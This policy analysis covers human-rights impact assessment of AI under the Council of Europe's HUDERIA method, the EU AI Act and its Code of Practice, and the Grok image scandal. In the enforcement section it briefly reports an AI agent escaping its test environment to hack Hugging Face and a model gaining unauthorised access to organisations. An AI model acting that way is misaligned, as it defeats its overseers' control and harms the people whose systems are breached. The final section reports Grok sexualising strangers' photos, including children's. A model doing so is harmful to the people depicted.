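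Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, said that negotiators had about a year and a half to satisfy countries with very different interests, so they agreed on principles and left the details for later, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). By May 2025 the signatories included the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). But at the committee's meeting a month earlier, officials were still urging states to ratify it so that it could enter into force. Using HUDERIA is currently voluntary for frontier developers.

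An assessment has four elements: COBRA, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Reviews follow for as long as the system is in use. Assessors may change the order or use only some of the elements.

To see how the method works, suppose a frontier developer plans to offer a chat assistant to 13- to 17-year-olds in six countries and expects 8 million of them to sign up. The assistant will help with homework but also talk about almost anything else. It has long-term memory, so in May it can bring up what a user told it in January.

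### Context-based risk analysis

COBRA begins with background research. A team of technical and non-technical members writes down what the system is for, where it will operate, what data it uses and how much people will supervise it. The team also lists everyone the system may affect. For the assistant, nobody at the company reads a reply before the teenager does, and the data include whatever teenagers confide. The people affected include the parents and classmates teenagers talk about, and children under 13 who lie about their age.

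Next the team looks for risk factors, which are features of a system or its surroundings that are associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe lists 34 questions about these factors, sorted into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Main subjects | Examples for the teenagers' assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application context | 10 | Sector, existing law, reach, past discrimination, children, environment | All the intended users are children, and there are 8 million of them |
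| Design and development context | 16 | Alternatives to AI, maturity of the technique, security, data, bias, testing, repurposing | Language models are hard to predict, and users may turn a homework helper into a companion |
| Deployment context | 8 | Privacy, profiling, staff training, human control, misuse, closeness to decisions | Memory builds up a profile of each user |

The team then works out which rights are at stake. To help, the Council describes 17 areas of concern, from physical and mental integrity to the rule of law, with typical AI risks and the relevant treaty articles for each. One area is children, who are less able than adults to tell when something is manipulating them or that they are talking to a machine. For the assistant, the team might identify five harms:

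- The assistant encourages a suicidal teenager to die (right to life, physical and mental integrity).
- Its memory reveals a secret, such as a pregnancy or a boy's relationship with another boy, to a relative who picks up the phone (privacy, non-discrimination and, in some homes, physical safety).
- A lonely user comes to rely on it and withdraws from friends (mental integrity, health).
- The company uses remembered conversations to target advertising (privacy, freedom of thought).
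- Speakers of a smaller language get worse answers (equality, education, access to information).

COBRA ends with triage, in which the team decides whether the system poses enough risk to need the rest of the assessment. The team also asks whether anyone should build or release the system at all, using what the Council calls "zero questions". They cover whether existing tools would do the job better, whether the system will meet its deployer's needs, whether it will treat groups fairly, whether the data are good enough, whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks, and how people might misuse the system.

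For the assistant, the most useful zero question is about the risk that AI adds to existing risks. A program can explain fractions without remembering a user's break-up, so the team should compare the assistant with a version that has no memory. Because several of the harms are grave, the team would go on to the remaining steps whatever the comparison showed.

### Stakeholder engagement

The team now identifies the groups to consult, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, chooses methods and carries out the consultation. To find their blind spots, team members ask how their education, income and workplace limit what they notice, which the Council calls "positionality reflection". Engineers in their thirties, for example, may be bad at guessing what a 14-year-old in another country hides from her parents.

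The developer would need to talk to teenagers in all six countries, including some who don't use chatbots, and to parents, teachers and people who answer crisis lines. A gay teenager who has told nobody cannot safely speak up at a school workshop, so the team might consult youth organisations or young adults who were once in that position. Parents and teenagers will also disagree, since many parents would like to read the conversations and a teenager may fear that. The Council says that children's best interests must be a primary consideration, but this does not settle who should see the conversations.

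Consultation can change the later ratings. If teenagers in two of the countries said they share a phone with siblings, the team would have to raise its estimate of how often the memory will expose a secret.

However, this whole element is optional. The Council says only that users can consider whether to run it, whereas Guiding Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with the people at risk, so a company could complete a HUDERIA assessment and still fall short of the Guiding Principles. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) also suggested giving participants adequate information about the AI system itself. The 2026 edition mentions only information about the system's potential implications and human rights impacts, so teenagers could give their views on the memory without learning what it stores.

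Detailed guidance on choosing and consulting stakeholders was due in 2025. According to the Council of Europe, the technology committee was still discussing a draft in April 2026, and some members wanted more emphasis on people whom a system affects indirectly. The committee's deadline is 31 December 2026.

### Rating the harms

In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could come about and then rates it. The suicidal teenager, for example, might mention feeling hopeless in several chats over a few weeks. The assistant might remember this, treat it as one of his usual subjects and stop suggesting that he get help, and nobody at the company would see the conversations. Describing this sequence shows the team where it could intervene, and that testing single conversations would miss the problem.

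The team rates each harm on scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three make up severity, as in the Guiding Principles. Scope covers how many people are affected and how long the effects last, and assessors should consider each group's "exposure", the share of its members who are affected. For example, speakers of a smaller language might make up 300,000 of the 8 million users, or under 4%, but if almost all of them get poor answers, their exposure is very high. The Council also asks about effects that build up, for example when several companies' chatbots have the same weakness.

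The Council does not say what counts as high or low on any of the four scales. It mentions risk matrices, numerical scores and rules as ways to combine the scales, and leaves the choice to the authorities or the project team. The ratings below are therefore illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Reversible? | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
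| Encouraging suicide | High | Low | No | Low for each user, high across all users | Few users, but some may die |
| Revealing a secret | High | Medium | No | Medium | Phones are often shared, and a relative cannot unlearn the secret |
| Reliance on the assistant | Medium | High | Partly | Medium | Many users are lonely; friendships can recover, but lost time cannot |
| Targeted advertising | Medium | High | Partly | High if the company plans it | It reaches every user; the company can delete data but not their influence |
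| Worse answers in a smaller language | Medium | Medium | Mostly | High | Tests before launch would probably show the gap; better answers can correct most errors |

The team should rate each harm separately for each affected group. Revealing that a boy has a boyfriend may lead to an awkward conversation with his family in one country and to a beating or arrest in another, and an average for all six would hide that difference.

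Probability is hard to rate because the Council defines it as the likelihood that a given impact will occur, without saying whether that means to one particular user or to any user. Suppose the assistant encourages one user in a million to attempt suicide each year. This is very unlikely to happen to any one teenager, but among 8 million users the company should expect about eight cases a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 3,000.

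HUDERIA lets the team define probability as either the risk to each user or the risk that the harm happens to someone, and the choice can decide which harm the company deals with first. Suppose the team scores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, and reversibility as 1 for "mostly", 2 for "partly" and 3 for "no". It then adds the three severity scores and multiplies the total by probability. Worse answers in the smaller language score (2 + 2 + 1) × 3 = 15. Encouraging suicide scores (3 + 1 + 3) × 1 = 7 if probability means the risk to each user, but 7 × 3 = 21 if it means the risk that it happens to someone.

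HUDERIA also permits the better rule in the Guiding Principles, which is to prioritize the most severe harms. That rule would put suicide and exposed secrets at the top. The Council says only that relative probability and severity should guide priorities, not which of the two should prevail.

### The mitigation plan and later reviews

The mitigation plan sets out what the organisation will do about each harm and who is responsible. The Council recommends a "mitigation hierarchy" with four levels: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people it has affected to their earlier position, and compensate them if nothing else works. No rating triggers a particular measure. If the developer took its illustrative ratings seriously, though, they would call for something like this:

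- **Suicide.** The company delays the launch until the assistant passes tests that simulate weeks of conversation in every language on offer. After launch, it directs users in crisis to local helplines and has trained staff check flagged conversations. It pays for counselling for survivors and compensates bereaved families.
- **Secrets.** The memory is off unless the user turns it on, needs a separate passcode, and never stores information about sexuality, pregnancy, health or religion.
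- **Reliance.** The assistant sends no messages to draw users back, and the company pays outside researchers to study heavy users.
- **Advertising.** The company decides not to use the conversations for advertising, which avoids the harm altogether.
- **Language.** The company launches in the smaller language only when the answers are about as good as in the others.

Some of these measures conflict with each other. Staff who check conversations for signs of suicide risk will read teenagers' secrets. A memory that stores nothing about health will not record that a user talked about killing himself last week. The Council asks teams to map such connections between harms before choosing measures. Here, the company might keep a warning flag for 30 days without keeping the words that triggered it.

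The plan should also tell users how to complain and seek a remedy. The team can then return to the zero questions. If the assistant keeps failing the crisis tests when its memory is on, the company could release it without memory or withhold it from teenagers.

Reviews continue until the organisation retires the system. Reasons for a new review include changes to the data or the model, security flaws, harmful incidents, new laws and shifts in how people behave. The Council sets no timetable and leaves the triggers to users of the method, although it says fast-changing settings may need more frequent reviews. Developers often replace the model behind a chat assistant several times a year, so this one would need new crisis tests each time. The company should also watch for unplanned changes in how people use the assistant. If most conversations shift from homework to loneliness, the product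 has become a companion, and its ratings for reliance and suicide are out of date.

### Models with no fixed use

The assistant is fairly easy to assess because its users, countries and features are known. The underlying model may also draft letters for a welfare office and serve thousands of other customers, so most of COBRA's questions about its application context, such as the sector and the number of people affected, have no single answer.

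The Council's main response is to say that assessors should update or repeat an assessment when a system's function changes. Its questions on design also cover repurposing, "dual-use" and "capability escalation". Repeating the assessment works for the Council's own example, in which a face recognition tool for logging in becomes a tool for finding petty criminals at a concert. But a frontier developer would have to repeat it for thousands of customers, many of whom change what they do with the model without telling the developer.

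Dividing the work would be more practical. The developer would answer the 16 design questions once for each model, because training data, security and resistance to misuse are largely the same in every setting. It would also fully assess its own most popular or most dangerous products, while large deployers would assess theirs using the developer's results. HUDERIA allows this, since users may take only the parts they need and may base their triage on scenarios. But the welfare office could do its share only if the developer passed on what it knew, which HUDERIA does not require.

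Frontier safety evaluations would fit into the developer's part. One design question is whether anyone has properly evaluated, verified and validated the model, and the Council treats gaps in testing as a risk factor. The results of a virology test or an attempt to jailbreak the model could therefore serve as evidence in a HUDERIA assessment. The Council does not say which tests are enough or what result should stop a release, so a developer would still need thresholds from elsewhere.

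HUDERIA deals poorly with catastrophic risks. None of its 17 areas of concern is about weapons or losing control of AI. An assessor could still include an engineered pandemic, because it threatens life and because COBRA has questions on malicious use and on systems that act with little human control. The more serious problem is that, at triage, a team may skip the rest of the assessment if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this lets a developer stop once it has judged a pandemic to be unlikely, however many people it would kill. The Council suggests that scoring methods take account of grave harms to a few people, but it gives no similar advice about grave but improbable harms. A frontier developer that used HUDERIA should therefore keep catastrophic harms in the assessment regardless of their probability.

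### Who assesses and who checks

The Council addresses HUDERIA to "public and private actors" and often refers to the project team, so organisations would usually assess their own systems. It has not yet said how developers and deployers should share the work, but guidance on roles is also due by the end of 2026. If a group of schools built an AI tutor on a frontier model, the schools would know the pupils and the developer would know the training data, so neither could answer all 34 questions alone.

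Nobody outside the organisation has to review the result, but the Council warns that errors may go unnoticed without peer review and independent evaluation. It also advises teams to consider hiring human rights specialists if the risks call for it. Where a technique has no track record in a sector, the Council recommends extra safeguards, such as closer human oversight, independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot. This advice applies especially to new frontier models, which often have no track record. But a developer could choose closer oversight instead of independent review, and it would set the terms of any review it commissioned.

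While the Council was still planning the method, two non-profits, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argued in *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* that an impact assessment produces a document but does not oblige anyone to change anything. They use a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which one party must explain itself to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that assesses itself is both parties. The likely result is what they call "human rights washing", in which an assessment makes a dangerous product look legitimate.

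| What the two groups recommended | The 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to carry out HUDERIA assessments | Voluntary |
| A public body that can approve products or demand changes | None |
| Access for assessors to design documents and training data | No right of access |
| Assessment from the first idea until after release | Included |
| Attention to the social setting and a wide range of rights | Included |
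| Published results | Suggested |
| Real decision-making power, such as a vote or veto, for marginalised groups | Optional consultation |
| A way to challenge an assessment | None, though people harmed should have access to remedies "where appropriate" |

The Council has adopted much of what the groups wanted an assessment to cover, but little that would hold a company accountable for its assessment. This is partly because HUDERIA is guidance and cannot create a regulator. A state could make HUDERIA compulsory and appoint a public body to review the results. The groups' main criticism will remain valid until a state does this for frontier developers.

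Two of their less prominent proposals would need no new law. They wanted rights-holders or their representatives, rather than the company, to judge how severe a harm is, and they wanted assessors to rate a harm as more severe when they are too uncertain to rate it properly. For the teenagers' assistant, the second rule would probably raise the rating for the scale of reliance from medium to high, because nobody yet knows how years of talking to a machine with a long memory affect a 13-year-old. The Council comes close to this rule by treating an untried technique as a heightened risk, but it does not tell teams to rate the harm itself as more severe.

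### Trials in Ukraine

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran a pilot of HUDERIA with local companies in 2024 and 2025. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise. According to Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice*, the companies' products included a video analytics platform, assistive technologies for people with autism or people recovering from trauma, a career planner, a fitness app, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing publicly available intelligence.

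Participants asked for basic training in human rights, which the organisers gave them during the pilot. They also wanted help checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. Even with a mentor, the companies found it hard to rate severity. The 2026 edition helps only a little, because it gives examples of reach, from a 60-person charity's chatbot to an identity system for 50 million people, but none of high, medium or low severity.

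The Council has done more on training. It launched a HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025 with about 90 participants, according to its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. Its technology committee is also studying how HUDERIA can work alongside other rules and standards, and has welcomed the idea of an online tool. Jordi Ascensi Sala, the head of Andorra's delegation, had called for simpler tools for start-ups and town councils at the panel Digital Watch reported on.

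Ukraine added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, in August 2025. David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk call the pilot a blueprint for putting the convention into practice, but Leslie has advised the Council on HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister, so neither is a neutral judge. They do not report any product that a company changed or dropped because of its assessment, or compare the companies' ratings with an outside assessor's. Every product they list had a specific purpose, so the pilot is no evidence that HUDERIA works for a general-purpose model.

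## The EU AI Act's two assessments

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some assessments compulsory, whereas HUDERIA is voluntary. Under Article 27, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk. If a public hospital sorts emergency patients with a system built on a frontier model, the hospital will have to assess the effects on patients' rights, the model's developer will have to assess systemic risk, and they will report to different authorities.

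### The deployer's assessment

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Two groups of deployers must carry out a FRIA, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 27*:

- **Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services,** if they use a system from the Annex III list. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, are exempt.
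- **Any deployer, public or private,** that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Most private employers belong to neither group, so they don't have to carry out a FRIA, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. A city council that uses a program to screen job applicants does, and its FRIA should consider the people the program might reject.

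The assessment must contain six things:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the system's provider has disclosed
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and a complaints procedure

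The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results and attaches a completed questionnaire. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, must write a template for the questionnaire. The deployer must do the assessment for the first use of a system and update it if circumstances change. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, and it can build on a data protection impact assessment it has already done.

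A FRIA requires less than the human rights impact assessment in the UN Guiding Principles. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or hire an outside assessor, though a non-binding recital encourages involving both. It requires a plan for what to do if harm occurs, but not a plan to prevent it. The deployer notifies the authority but does not need its permission, so Article 27 does not stop a deployer from going ahead after finding a serious risk. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) adds that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies, so a deployer that worked only from those 23 could miss some.

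No deployer has to carry out a FRIA yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, to which Article 27 does not apply, now start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. Systems already on the market in December 2027 do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

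### A template from Catalonia

Some public bodies have not waited for the official questionnaire. In January 2025 the Catalan Data Protection Authority published a FRIA method with four worked cases. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, developed the method with a group of data protection officers.

The method has three stages. First, the team answers questions about the system, the people it affects and the rights at stake. Second, it rates the danger to each right from low to very high. It derives a likelihood from the probability of harm and the share of people exposed, and a severity from the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it, then uses a table to combine the two into one rating. Third, the team chooses protective measures and rates the danger to each right again to see how much remains.

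Suppose a university wants to use a program to predict which students will drop out. The team assessing the program might worry that it will flag students from poor districts more often, and that tutors will expect less of the students it flags. The team would rate non-discrimination and privacy separately, without averaging the ratings, so strong data security could not make up for unfair predictions. If the university removed home addresses from the data, the team would rate non-discrimination again.

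The Catalan method treats the number of people affected as part of likelihood, whereas the Guiding Principles treat it as part of severity. Under the Catalan method, a grave harm to a few people keeps its high severity rating, but their small number lowers the likelihood rating and therefore the final rating.

The authority tried the method on a tool for predicting student dropout, a decision aid for personnel managers, a system that uses medical images in cancer treatment, and a voice assistant for older people. The teams were able to use the questions to produce a rating for each right and a list of measures. Mantelero concluded that a short questionnaire can work if experts interpret the answers, and that a longer form cannot replace the experts. Like the HUDERIA pilot in Ukraine, the trials are evidence that organisations can complete such an assessment, but not that the ratings are correct.

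### The developer's assessment

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

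A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models.

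Harm to rights is therefore part of the legal definition, but the first condition excludes much of it. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly may harm thousands of people, but if much weaker models do the same, a developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and so is not systemic.

### How the Code of Practice deals with rights

Article 55 does not spell out how to assess systemic risk. Most large developers rely for this on a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the Commission and that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for each model in the class:

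- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

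Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list candidate risks under five headings, including fundamental rights, and draw on examples such as privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, public mental health and child sexual abuse material. They then examine the nature and sources of each candidate and decide which are systemic.

If a developer decides that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk, it must treat that risk much like a biological one. It must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The main difference is that for the four named risks, the developer must set thresholds as measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. For other risks, including discrimination, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This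 is sensible because unfair treatment does not always increase with capability.

The developer decides whether a rights harm gets this treatment, and every risk it adds means more tests, more paperwork and possibly another outside evaluator. The one check on this decision is the Model Report, which the developer must send to the AI Office before release and which describes how it looked for risks under all five headings. If the report has only a sentence on privacy, an official can ask for more. The public may see only a summary, which the developer has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

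The Code also allows human rights methods. Samwald and colleagues list interviews with members of the public and community consultations, including on how models affect vulnerable groups, as ways to gather information about a risk. For monitoring after release, they suggest frequent dialogue with the people affected. Because these are only examples, a signatory could include something like BSR's interviews in a safety assessment, but it could also comply by using web searches and expert panels, without speaking to anyone outside its own field.

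The rules on incident reporting are firmer about rights, though they apply only after harm has happened. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's role. The limit is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

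### When outsiders must test the model

For each systemic risk, signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own evaluations. The Code allows two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could happen, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no other known reason to think it is more dangerous. The reference model can be one that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or one that has since passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

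This exception is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It should rarely apply to a new frontier model, which usually beats its predecessors on benchmarks. But the developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially raise the risk, and a model exempted this way can become the reference for the next one. A developer could in principle release a series of slightly better models, each compared only with the last, until the newest is much more capable than the one outsiders tested. The AI Office would have to notice this in the Model Reports, where the developer must justify every use of the exception.

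The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception may matter more for rights harms, because the Code requires significant expertise in the risk as well as technical skill, and few organisations are experts in both discrimination law and testing frontier models.

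The Code is stricter about independence than many private contracts. An external evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and must be free to reach its own conclusions. Evaluators should also get adequate computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests). The signatory must attach any available reports to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

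However, the signatory chooses the evaluator and only has to explain its choice. The Code does not specify who should pay the evaluator or how large a fee would make it financially dependent. Presumably a non-profit that earned 2% of its income from one developer would qualify, while a consultancy that earned 60% would not.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. A university group could use this access to test how a model treats asylum seekers without the developer commissioning the study, though the developer would still have to accept the group's application.

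### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. No Chinese developer was on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign.

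Article 55 also binds companies that don't sign the Code, but they have to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. According to Bertuzzi, signatories should face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But under the Digital Omnibus, the Code creates no legal presumption that a signatory complies, so the AI Office could find that a company had followed every measure in the Code and still broken Article 55.

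### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman said in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

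The Commission's power to evaluate models could matter most for independent assessment. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf if a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission would then choose the assessor, whereas under the Code the company does.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*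 (2026), which relays a Euronews report, these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) describes this as an investigation and notes that lawyers contest whether the Act covers the incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The developer of a model that breaks out of a test before release could therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development,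 and signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout development. Applying the Act to such incidents fits its purpose better, because a model can damage other people's computers before it goes on the market.

Up to early December 2026, the only known enforcement of Article 55 consists of requests for information, which do not mean that the AI Office has found a breach. It is too early to tell whether the office will test a model itself. The office's dependence on companies for information is a weakness. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to 高. The office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public, so people who believe a model has harmed their rights can at least write to it.

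National authorities, which will receive the FRIAs, are further behind. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be its point of contact.

### What falls between the two

| | Article 27 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Certain deployers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
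| What they assess | One system in one use | A model across its foreseeable uses |
| Rights | The whole subject | One of five headings under which to look for systemic risks |
| Outside assessor | Not required | Required by the Code, with two exceptions |
| Who receives the result | National authority | AI Office |
| In force | From December 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

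Critics of the split argue that nobody has to assess how the developer's decisions affect rights. The developer chooses the training data, the languages it tests, the opinions the model refuses to discuss and what the product remembers about its users. A welfare office that buys a system built on the model cannot inspect those choices. It may rely on an existing assessment by the system's provider, but that provider is often a third company that knows little more about the model than the office does. European civil society groups raised a similar objection in spring 2025, when a draft of the Code treated rights as something developers could merely consider. The final text requires developers to look for risks to rights, but allows them to conclude that there are none.

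The chat assistant for teenagers described in connection with HUDERIA would fall into this gap. Its use is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the company is not providing a public service, so nobody has to carry out a FRIA. Under Article 55, the company would have to consider privacy and mental health as possible systemic risks. It might then conclude that a leaked secret on a shared phone is unrelated to advanced capabilities. If so, the second assessment would not cover the harm either, although data protection law would still apply.

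Defenders of the split reply that harm to rights depends on use. The same model can help a claimant write an appeal or help an official reject one. Whether an interference with a right is lawful depends on its purpose, necessity and proportionality, and on what remedies exist. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know any of these in advance. The Act also closes part of the gap, because Article 9 requires whoever puts a high-risk system on the market, including a frontier developer selling its own hiring tool, to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights.

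The reply is right that only someone who knows the welfare office and its claimants can judge proportionality. But if dependence on use excused developers from assessing harms to rights, it would also excuse them from assessing catastrophic harms. A model that can design a toxin causes harm only if someone asks it for a design and then makes the toxin. Under the Code, developers address this by writing scenarios and testing for the abilities each one requires, and they could do the same for many harms to rights. Before any deployer buys a model, developers can measure whether it repeats personal data from its training, marks down applicants who write in a second language, or gives worse legal advice in Romanian than in German.

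The division of work suggested for HUDERIA would therefore suit the Act too. The AI Office could move towards it without a new law by asking for more detail on rights in Model Reports. But the definition of systemic risk limits how far the Office can go. Discrimination that weaker models also produce would still fall outside Article 55, even if a frontier model spread it to far more people.

The Digital Omnibus brings the supervision of models and systems closer together, but not their assessment. It extends the AI Office's sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, with some exceptions. The office can therefore examine both a model and its developer's own chatbot. If a system is part of a very large online platform, the starting point is instead the platform's risk assessment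 under the Digital Services Act.

### The corporate due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns much of the UN Guiding Principles into law, but it may not cover every major AI developer. The EU adopted it in 2024 and narrowed it in early 2026. From July 2029, it will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies of any size with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are well over that threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered only if their EU turnover exceeds it. Mistral AI, a French company, is currently too small.

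Even for the companies it covers, the directive mostly concerns their suppliers. A developer would have to examine the treatment of workers who label its training data, or the mines that supply metals for its chips. The directive also covers the distribution, transport and storage of products, but not what customers do with them. A developer would therefore have no duty under the directive to assess a security service's use of its model to identify dissidents, although the Guiding Principles would cover that use. The directive does apply to a company's own operations, which arguably include running a chatbot for the public. If so, a large developer would have to assess its chatbot's effects on users' rights, but no court has yet had to decide this.

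## Grok's sexualised images and the Digital Services Act

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's public account would post the altered picture in the same thread. Some of the people in the photos were children. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess a risky new feature before launching it.

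X introduced the photo-editing feature on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and demand rose sharply, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

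The people pictured had usually not asked Grok for the images. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster. Under one teenager's post, other users told Grok to put her in a bikini and then in a sexual pose, and it complied.

### Counting the images

AI Forensics, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each used AI models to count the sexualised images in a large set of Grok's pictures. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's sample counts.

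| | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, showed sexualised women |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million, were sexualised |

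The New York Times and the CCDH used different samples and definitions, but both estimated that Grok had posted millions of sexualised images. AI Forensics did not extrapolate beyond the images it had collected. The number of images showing children is much less certain. The CCDH found 101 in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000, so each image it found represents about 231. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics, which looked mostly at the days before the surge, found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire among its 20,000.

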